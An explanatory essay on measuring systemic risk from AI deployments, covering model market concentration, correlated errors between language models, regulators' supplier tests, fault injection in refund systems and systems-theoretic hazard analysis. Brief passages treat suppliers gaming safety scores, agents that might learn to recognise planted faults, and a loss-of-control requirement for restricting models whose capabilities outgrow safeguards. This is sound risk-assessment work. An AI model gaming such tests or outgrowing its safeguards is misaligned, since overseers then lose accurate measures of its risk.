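Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

If three models have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of all deployments, the index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. This is also the chance that two deployments picked at random use the same model, because the chance that both use a given model is the square of its share. Dividing 1 by the index gives about 2.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.6 equally popular models.

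Concentration affects the size of failures more than their total. Suppose that each model independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious flaw that affects every deployment using it:

| Market | Index | Average share of deployments affected | Chance that any are affected | Chance that at least half are affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Shares of 50, 30 and 20% | 0.38 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
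| Ten equally popular models | 0.10 | 1% | 9.6% | About 1 in 40 million |

With more models, failures are more frequent but smaller. In the second row, the index is far below 1, but one model still serves half of all deployments, so that half is as likely to fail together as in a market with one model. The index alone doesn't show this risk, so reports that use it should also give the largest model's share.

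### What the available figures cover

To calculate the index, an analyst needs to know how many deployments use each model. Providers have this information in their logs, but the published figures measure other things.

Researchers measure concentration among open models, which anyone can download and run, using download counts from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cleans these counts and applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to them. Old models collect a disproportionate number of downloads, so one version of its measure counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. The counts don't cover commercial models that customers reach over the internet, and they don't show whether a download serves one hobbyist or a million customers.

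For the industry as a whole, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases. They then calculated each company's share of the relationships in each layer of the industry:

| Layer | Companies | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
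|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 |

These values are lower than 0.38, but they are based on documented relationships rather than use, so a contract worth billions can count as much as a small trial. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would give higher figures. The order of the layers is more informative than the values. Chips and computing are more concentrated than models, so two companies that carefully chose different models may still depend on the same hardware supplier.

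Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, although their measures disagree. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all companies have equal shares to nearly 1 when one company has everything, went up. But the reciprocal of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index also went up, which means that the index itself fell. The Gini coefficient can rise while the index falls when many small companies enter a market. If 97 tiny models took 1 per cent of the three-model market between them, the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.2 to 0.97, while the index would fall from 0.38 to 0.37. The newcomers would barely change the chance that two deployments share a model, so the Gini coefficient is a poor guide to common-mode risk.

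### Different names, shared origins

Counting model names can miss shared models because companies resell and adapt each other's models. Cen and colleagues' data include IBM renting models from OpenAI for some clients' applications, and ByteDance using OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. A survey that asked companies for their supplier's name could record IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as three separate sources.

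Developers often build open models from existing ones, by fine-tuning them, which means training them further for a particular purpose, or by compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. In a market of only these 147 models, all equally popular, the concentration index would be 0.007 if each model were counted separately and 1 if models were grouped by ancestor.

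The true risk is somewhere between those figures, because fine-tuning changes some behaviour and leaves the rest. Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, but they compared the models' descriptions and metadata and did not test whether related models make the same mistakes.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Research on this question began with concerns about hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used the term algorithmic monoculture for competing employers all adopting the same algorithm. They showed mathematically that these employers can make worse decisions as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied a related effect, outcome homogenization, in which the same people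 receive the same bad result from every decision-maker. They suspected that models built from shared components would produce it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how alike the mistakes of different models are. They looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

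| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Shared origins explained only part of this agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a basic architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6, whereas the average pair agreed about 30 points more often than chance. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

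Random choice is too low a baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Agreement was still above chance, averaging 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for the pairs with the least similar writing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They measured similarity by compressing two models' texts together, since texts with shared patterns compress better.

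This correction probably goes too far. If all 38 models give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same web pages, the method treats the answer as tempting and removes it from the score, even though a regulator would worry about exactly that kind of error. Kim, Garg and colleagues' comparison overstates the overlap and Tieman and Markou's understates it, so the true overlap is probably between their estimates.

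The results are more worrying for models that check each other's work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, a second judge would catch only about 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92 per cent if their errors were independent. In a payments department, replacing the checking agent's model with a rival company's would therefore help much less than one might expect.

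Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with ρ = 0.56 count as 1.41. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the mixed group of eleven. A less accurate checker can be more independent and still be a worse choice.

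The same idea can correct the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Two random deployments use the same model with probability *H*. Otherwise they use different models, whose errors correlate at ρ. If deployments of the same model always err together, the average correlation between two deployments is

$$H_\rho = H + \rho\,(1-H).$$

In the market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a correlation of 0.56 raises the index from 0.38 to 0.73, so the three models offer about as much protection as 1.4 independent ones. When shares are equal, the index equals the reciprocal of Hossain and colleagues' effective number.

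The accuracy of the correction depends on the value of ρ, which varies a lot between tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most of the models formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, correlated at only 0.12. A ρ of 0.12 would raise the index only to 0.45. The low correlation between Claude and Gemini also contradicts the finding that the most accurate models are the most alike, though two models that rarely make errors have few errors to compare.

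Difficulty also affects how often models fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that language models had written for the same task. The programs tended to fail on the same inputs, and those from the same model were especially alike on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value. A correlation measured on routine cases may therefore be too low for the unusual cases that cause accidents. A company can estimate its own ρ by giving each model in its payment chain the same set of forged invoices, including some very odd ones, and recording which invoices each model misses.

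### What regulators count

Financial regulators already have numerical tests for dependence on shared suppliers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out when a technology supplier counts as critical to finance, which brings it under direct EU oversight. The rules cover technology services in general, so they can apply to a company that supplies AI models. The first step uses thresholds, and a supplier has to meet all of them:

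| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Reach | It supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in one category, such as banks, and those firms hold 10% or more of the category's assets |
| Importance of its customers | For banks, it serves at least one that is systemically important worldwide, or three others that are systemically important; a similar test applies to other financial firms |
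| Substitutability | For 10% or more of the firms in a category, no alternative supplier has the capacity, or moving to one would be highly difficult |

In the second step, supervisors judge how badly an interruption would affect the firms and whether suppliers rely on the same subcontractors.

These rules solve the data problem for one industry, because financial firms have to keep registers of their technology suppliers, and supervisors use those registers to calculate the shares. The rules also handle overlap better than the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which assumes that each deployment uses one model. If every bank used the same three suppliers, each supplier's reach would be 100 per cent.

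The substitutability test is about outages. A bank that can switch suppliers within an hour is loosely coupled if the service stops. But if the model is running normally and approving forged invoices, the bank has no reason to switch, and the substitute may approve them too. A test for AI suppliers would need to measure how often the likely substitute makes the same mistakes.

The EU's AI Act, which applies to all industries, uses a simpler measure of reach. When the Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, it presumes that the model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The count is easy to check, but unlike a share, it doesn't show whether those businesses have alternatives. It may also miss businesses that reach the model through a reseller.

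In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposes measures closer to a common-mode count. It suggests counting how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model and each source of training data, and how many critical AI services depend on one supplier or a group of connected suppliers. The Board uses the number of institutions per model or data source as a proxy for the risk that AI will make institutions act alike, because direct measures, such as stress test results, were not available. It also found little evidence so far that AI had made markets move together.

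Regulators would have to collect data more often to keep up with model changes. Of the 28 financial authorities that responded to the Board's survey, fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. An annual count could easily miss a model that changed while its name stayed the same.

Outages may offer a more direct test. The Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume and price swings changed when ChatGPT went down. An outage removes one shared model from many deployments at once, so the size of the reaction shows how much people were relying on it.

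### When sharing helps and when it harms

Sharing can also improve results, as Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found when they compared one agent that served several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for merging code, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends sharing a food order or booking. In each, one person's request limited what the others could have. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with team members able to message each other:

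| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured a person's special request about twice as often as the teams did, across all the models tested.

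The single agent could see and rank every request, while separate agents often left the ranking to each other. When the number of teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Better instructions closed the gap in some settings. After the researchers told the clinic's agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95 per cent, above the single agent's.

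These results are evidence in favour of sharing an agent, but they provide little evidence about sharing a model, because the teams and the single agent all ran on the same one. The researchers also did not introduce any faults. A single agent that misunderstood the clinic's rules could mishandle every patient. A fair test of that risk would give the same false rule to the single agent and to one member of the team.

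Using the same model for separate decisions can do harm when a good result requires people or agents to make different choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services with limited capacity. They could complete eight jobs if they split up, but they had identical instructions and could not see each other's choices. When they all responded to the same good news by choosing the same service, they completed fewer jobs than they could have by choosing at random with well-chosen odds. In the flash crash, many programs similarly reacted to the same prices in the same way.

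In hiring, the effect depends on whose interests are considered. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using models picked at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of that 20 per cent may have been unsuitable. If all the employers used one model for the same job description, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview, because every employer would choose the same quarter.

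A second simulation limited each employer to one hire, so an employer whose first choice went elsewhere moved down its list. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the top-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose among them. Accuracy mattered more than diversity for employers, who did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best when each used one of the latest models from five companies, even though those models make similar mistakes.

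Two later studies give reasons to doubt that monoculture is as harmful as its critics feared. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are not convinced that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and they warn against relying on the analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. Raghavan helped start the debate with the 2021 paper. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible fall in total welfare in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk, but it does not settle the question for other models of monoculture.

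Both studies concern who gets a job or a loan, and their conclusions carry over poorly to payments or power supplies, where the timing of failures matters. A bank can absorb a thousand wrong payments spread over a year more easily than a thousand in one afternoon, when the staff who could recall them are all busy. A company that chooses the most popular model gets the full benefit of its accuracy, while much of the harm from simultaneous failures falls on other companies and their customers. No single buyer therefore has much reason to reduce concentration, even if every buyer knows the index.

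## Can the measures show that one AI deployment is riskier than another?

A company might be choosing between two refund systems. In system A, one model recommends a decision and a person approves it. In system B, three agents work through a shared memory and no person takes part. The company could map both systems, plant false claims in them, time its reviewers and ask the suppliers which models they use. The results can show that B is riskier only if they describe comparable things in the two systems.

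### What a fair comparison needs

Both sets of results have to concern the same hazard, here a refund to someone not entitled to one. Leveson and colleagues objected that Perrow's chart never specified the event whose likelihood it ranked, and test results can have the same defect. If A's supplier planted forged receipts and B's supplier planted requests for other customers' addresses, comparing the two pass rates does not show which deployment is riskier.

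The two deployments also need the same system boundary. If an analyst treats the bank's recall desk as part of A but not of B, only A gets credit for refunds the bank recovers.

The company also needs to know how many requests each system handles. If A and B each issue five wrong refunds a year, but A handles 50,000 requests and B handles 400,000, A's rate of wrong refunds is eight times as high.

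### From likelihood to loss

With those conditions met, some of the measures fit into a simple estimate of likelihood:

$$\text{wrong refunds per request} = c \times p \times (1 - r),$$

where *c* is the share of requests that contain a false claim, *p* the share of those that the system pays, and *r* the share of wrong payments that staff recover. As before, the company's records supply *c* and fault injection supplies *p*. A recovery drill supplies *r*.

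In the earlier example, one request in 200 contained a false claim and the agents paid 30 per cent of these, which made 15 wrong refunds per 10,000 requests. B has 15 lasting wrong refunds per 10,000 requests if its refunds become final before anyone can react. If A pays 10 per cent of the false claims and staff recover 60 per cent of the money, A has 2.

Cyclomatic complexity doesn't belong in this formula because nobody knows how many wrong refunds an extra arrow in the graph adds. The share of other companies using the same model doesn't belong in it either, because that share affects whether many companies fail together, not how often any one of them fails.

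Severity is mostly missing from the measures. The figures below are invented, like those above:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds per 10,000 requests | 2 | 15 |
| Requests a year | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Wrong refunds a year | 10 | 600 |
| Average wrong refund | $500 | $20 |
| Loss a year | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| Loss per request | 10 cents | 3 cents |

B makes more mistakes and loses more in a year, but A loses more per request because it handles expensive goods, not because of its design. If A took over B's requests and kept its own error rate, it would lose only $1,600 a year. A company deciding which system to buy should therefore test both on the same requests, while an insurer estimating what each will cost needs the yearly loss.

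The slack ratio is relevant to severity when one fault affects many requests. B handles about 46 requests an hour, so if staff need six hours to stop a faulty policy, B will process about 270 requests under it first.

### Adding up the scores

Most buyers would like a single number. The table gives each system one value for each of the five kinds of measure. The complexity scores come from the dependency graphs, drawn with each model as a separate point, and the other values are illustrative:

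| Measure | System A | System B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 6 | B |
| Planted false claims that the system pays | 10% | 30% | B |
| Slack ratio | 4 | 0.5 | B |
| Chance that a faulty model update arrives before the provider withdraws it | 25% | 5% | A |
| Similar companies that use the same model | 20% | 50% | B |

For the slack ratio, staff need six hours to respond in both cases, but refunds become final after 24 hours in A and three hours in B. A uses an alias for its model and B pins a version, so only changes that bypass the pin can affect B.

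To add these values, an analyst has to put them on one scale. One way is to divide each value by the larger of the two, so that the worse system always scores 1. The analyst inverts the slack ratio first, because a high ratio is good. The weighted average then depends on the weights:

| Method | System A | System B | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.41 | 0.84 | B |
| 60% of the weight on updates, 10% on each other measure | 0.70 | 0.52 | A |
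| Equal weights, but with each value divided by the worst in the market | 0.27 | 0.23 | A |

The ranking reverses once updates carry more than about 48 per cent of the weight. A company that had just lost a week to a faulty update might well weight updates that heavily, and nothing in Perrow's work would show that to be a mistake.

The last row is more troubling, because the weights are equal and the ranking still reverses. It assumes that the worst systems on the market have a complexity of 40, pay every planted claim, have a slack ratio of 0.01 and all use one model, but that no system is more exposed to a provider's updates than A. When scores are scaled against those worst cases, B's bad scores look small and A's one bad score is the worst possible. Two honest analysts could therefore use the same measurements and equal weights but disagree about which system is riskier, because they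 assumed different worst cases.

### A weaker rule

A safer rule is dominance, which counts one deployment as riskier than another only if it is at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one. The rule needs no weights or common scale. It cannot rank A and B, because B is worse on four measures but better on one.

The rule still has some use. If A's owner pins the model and cuts the update exposure to 5 per cent, B is worse on four measures and equal on the fifth, so the rule ranks B as riskier however the measures are weighted. Applying the rule also showed the easiest way to improve A.

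But the rule is often silent. If five measures were unrelated to each other and never tied, the chance that one of two deployments was worse on all five would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

If the measures were independent, each additional one would halve the chance that one deployment scores higher than the other on all of them. Real measures tend to rise together with a system's size, so this result would be more common in practice, though sometimes it would only mean that one system is bigger. A trivial difference on a single measure can also prevent a ranking, so analysts should decide beforehand how large a difference must be to count.

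Dominance also requires every measure to track risk in the assumed direction, and cyclomatic complexity may not. Suppose B's owner adds an automated monitor that cuts the share of planted claims that get paid from 30 to 5 per cent. The monitor adds arrows, which raises complexity, so the rule cannot rank the unmonitored version as riskier. An analyst would do better to leave complexity out of the rule until someone shows that it predicts failures.

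### What incident databases record

The obvious evidence would be records of real accidents, and public databases now hold thousands of AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counts 1,460 in the volunteer-supplied AI Incident Database and 9,218 in an OECD monitor. Both draw mainly on news reports. The OECD's software groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it may count one incident several times if newspapers cover it again later.

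Calculating an accident rate from either count requires knowing how much people used the systems. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the data fields of the AI Incident Database and of AIAAIC, a similar collection. The fields include date, developer, deployer, country, sector and harmed parties, but not the amount of use. Seven contributors submitted more than 70 per cent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so what those seven people read affects the totals.

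The bias makes obscure companies look safer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. OpenAI had more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, but that is likely for a firm with so many users, even if its products were unusually safe.

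Mengesha and colleagues show how far a count and a rate can diverge. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when US users sought support about it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers then estimated the totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought this support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
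| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The number of incidents grew sixfold while the estimated rate nearly halved. The rate is uncertain, however, because Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate. They took that failure rate from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations and applied it to every chatbot, so the fall comes entirely from one company's figures. With rough allowances for error, their model gave a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while the rate fell, and a 32 per cent probability that the trend was too unclear to classify.

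Usage data appear to be missing or private for most kinds of harm. Self-driving cars are a partial exception, because regulators collect crash reports and Waymo publishes its mileage. New laws will not fill the gap soon. The EU requires some providers to report serious incidents but does not require authorities to publish the reports, and the laws in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most serious events.

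Testing Perrow's ideas would also require detailed accounts of incidents. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), existing databases mostly hold high-level information, whereas a draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies to report the chain of events and the root causes. Investigators with access to such reports could use them to separate system accidents from component failures.

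### What graphs have predicted elsewhere

Ordinary software has records that AI lacks, because developers log the defects they fix. Zimmermann and Nagappan (2008), in *Predicting Defects using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs*, used the position of each part of Windows Server 2003 in the program's dependency graph to predict which parts would be defective. The share of defective parts that their models found was 10 percentage points higher than the share found by models based on code complexity. The graph measures also identified 60 per cent of the parts that Windows developers considered critical, twice as many as the complexity measures did.

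Premraj and Herzig (2011) repeated the study on three open-source Java programs in *Network versus Code Metrics to Predict Defects*. When they trained and tested on random portions of the same release, graph measures improved accuracy by 20 to 25 per cent. In more realistic tests, where they trained on one release and predicted defects in the next, or trained on one program and tested on another, the graph measures had no advantage over eight simple code measures.

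*Revisiting the Impact of Dependency Network Metrics on Software Defect Prediction* (Gong, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in 30 versions of nine programs. The table shows how often adding graph measures to code measures clearly helped to rank defective files above sound ones. An improvement counts as clear if it was statistically significant and larger than a medium-sized effect.

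| Source of the training data | Clear improvement |
|---|---|
| The same version | 19 of 30 tests |
| Earlier versions of the same program | 9 of 21 tests |
| A different program | 0 of 30 tests |

Comparing refund systems from two companies is most like the bottom row. Even there, the graph measures that describe a file's place in the whole program clearly improved results in up to 16 of the 30 tests when the aim was to find the most defects for a given amount of inspection.

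The strongest counter-evidence is *Putting it All Together* (Bird and colleagues, 2009), which combined the dependency graph with a record of who had worked on which component. On Windows Vista and six releases of the programming tool Eclipse, the combined network predicted failures as well as or better than earlier methods, including failures in the next release, with precision and recall as high as 85 per cent. A map of an AI deployment might likewise predict failures better if it showed who maintains each prompt and tool.

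Size explains part of what graph measures seem to predict. *Does class size matter?* (2021) estimated how much of the link between the connections and defects of classes, the units into which programmers divide code, is explained by their length. In one estimate, length accounted for about 62 per cent of the link, and it played a significant part in four of the five systems in one dataset. Results for other measures were mixed. *Evaluation of Software Product Quality Metrics* (2020) reports that most common code measures rise with the number of lines.

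Simulations of power grids can test whether connectivity predicts the size of a failure. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They compared the size of each blackout with connectivity loss, the average share of power plants that a point on the grid can no longer reach. This measure is similar to reach in a dependency graph. The correlation was 0.48 overall, which accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in blackout size, and it ranged from 0.14 to 0.62 depending on how they chose which points to remove. Many disturbances that reduced connectivity by less than a tenth still caused very large blackouts.

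The map failed because it leaves out the physical laws that redistribute current across the network when a line fails, rather than just moving it to the neighbouring line. The amount of power a point carried mattered more. Removing the ten busiest points blacked out 72 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random points and 5 per cent for the quietest. Weighting each arrow in a refund system by the money that depends on it would be a comparable improvement and easy to test.

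All this evidence is indirect. The software studies predicted which part of a program would have a defect, not which of two programs would cause more harm. The blackouts were simulated. Wolf's refinery study is the closest precedent for comparing whole systems by their accidents, and size may also explain its result.

### A study that would test the measures

A direct test would need several dozen deployments that do the same job and share a hazard. Take 60 refund systems at different companies, each handling 100,000 requests a year:

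1. The researchers fix the hazard, the boundary and the level of detail, and publish them.
2. Two raters score every system separately, without seeing its incident log. If they often disagree about which of two systems scores worse, the study stops there.
3. The researchers deposit the scores with an outside party, together with their predictions and the result that would count against them.
4. Other testers plant faults in a copy of each system and count how many end in a payment. These faults have to differ from the ones that the raters used for scoring, or the test would only show that a measure agrees with itself.
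5. For a year, the companies record wrong refunds, near misses and the number of requests. Investigators who have not seen the scores decide which cases involved several interacting failures.
6. The researchers check whether the scores predict the incident rate better than a count of components does, in companies whose data they did not use to set any weights.

Planted faults give results within weeks, but they cannot replace the year of observation, because even REPA's successful predictions were about responses to inserted errors, not failures in live use. Zhao's tests on agent runs showed that the component count is a hard baseline to outperform.

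The study would probably show whether systems with high scores make more wrong refunds, but not whether they have more system accidents. Suppose the 30 systems with low scores make 2 wrong refunds per 100,000 requests and the 30 with high scores make 4. The expected totals are 60 and 120, and chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. But if only one wrong refund in 50 results from several interacting failures, the study would record fewer than four such cases a year. The researchers would need about 67 cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubled rate, which would take almost 19 years. They could shorten this by also counting interacting failures that staff caught in time, or by recruiting more companies.

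### Gaming the scores

Once a score affects sales or insurance premiums, suppliers will try to improve the score. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists easily gamed standards and organisations that treat risk management as an end in itself among the lessons of past disasters. It cites Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX 8 had performed well in a military tanker. The version in the airliner differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. A supplier could similarly sell a refund system to a phone shop using test results from a bookshop, where fraudsters have less to gain.

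Gaming distorts some measures more than others. A supplier can lower cyclomatic complexity by drawing three agents as one box, without changing the system. It can improve the slack ratio by timing its most alert reviewers. But the easiest way to hold back a faulty update is to pin the model and test new versions, which protects a company even if it does so only for the score. Buyers should rely most on measures that a supplier can improve only by changing the system.

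A supplier cannot train its agents to recognise planted faults if outside testers choose the faults, keep them secret and replace them regularly. Unannounced drills similarly prevent reviewers from preparing for the test. When deployments are compared by dominance, a supplier can escape an unfavourable verdict by insisting on one more measure on which its product does well, so the list of measures should be closed before anyone sees the results.

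### Analysing hazards without a score

A stronger objection is that an index is unnecessary. Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards in a particular design, and it produces requirements instead of a score. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes five steps: define the losses, hazards and system boundary; draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive; identify unsafe control actions; work out why they might occur; and derive requirements to prevent them.

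A control action can be unsafe in several ways, which *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) sets out in applying the method to a hospital robot. For system B, the control action to examine is the payment agent's instruction to issue a refund:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example in system B |
|---|---|
| Someone or something gives it when it should not | The agent pays a customer who kept the goods |
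| It is missing when needed | The agent never pays a customer who returned them, which matters if the company counts that as a loss |
| It comes too early or too late | The agent pays before the checking agent has finished |
| It has the wrong duration or content | The agent pays twice, or pays the wrong amount |

An early payment could happen if the payment agent finds the intake agent's summary in the shared memory and treats the lack of an objection from the checking agent as approval. The payment software must therefore release money only if it finds a completed check with the same request number and amount. None of the five measures would have led to that rule. The analysis can also cover accidents in which every component works as specified, because it covers inadequate control as well as broken parts.

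Leveson and colleagues argue that the most effective protection removes a hazard or makes it much less likely without adding backup components. If B could send refunds only to the card that paid for the goods, an outsider with a stolen order number would gain nothing, but the dependency graph and the slack ratio would stay the same.

Researchers have recently applied STPA to several kinds of AI. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to find hazards in agents that call tools, and proposes strict rules for which tool outputs may influence which later actions. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithmic tools in the public sector, stakeholders who had no part in running a tool mapped its control structure, and the researchers used their maps in a full analysis.

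STPA can't show whether A or B is riskier, though. It is a worst-case method, so it shows how a wrong refund could happen but not how often. Counting the unsafe control actions in A and B would not help, because a careful team finds more of them than a careless one. Two teams may also produce different lists for the same system, just as two raters may produce different scores.

The hazard analysis provides the named loss, the boundary and the list of plausible faults to plant that a measurement needs. Measurement then shows which scenarios deserve attention and whether a fix worked. If engineers add the rule about completed checks and the share of planted claims that B pays falls from 30 to 4 per cent, they have good evidence that B is safer against that kind of fault than it was last month. They can be more confident about this than about any comparison between A and B, because the hazard,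 boundary, requests and planted faults all stayed the same.

The requirements themselves also depend on measurement. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a requirement that the system detect when a model's capabilities outgrow its safeguards, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. To apply it, someone has to decide when capabilities have outgrown safeguards. For a refund system, engineers could repeat the planted faults after every model update and bring back human approval whenever the share paid rises above a limit set in advance.
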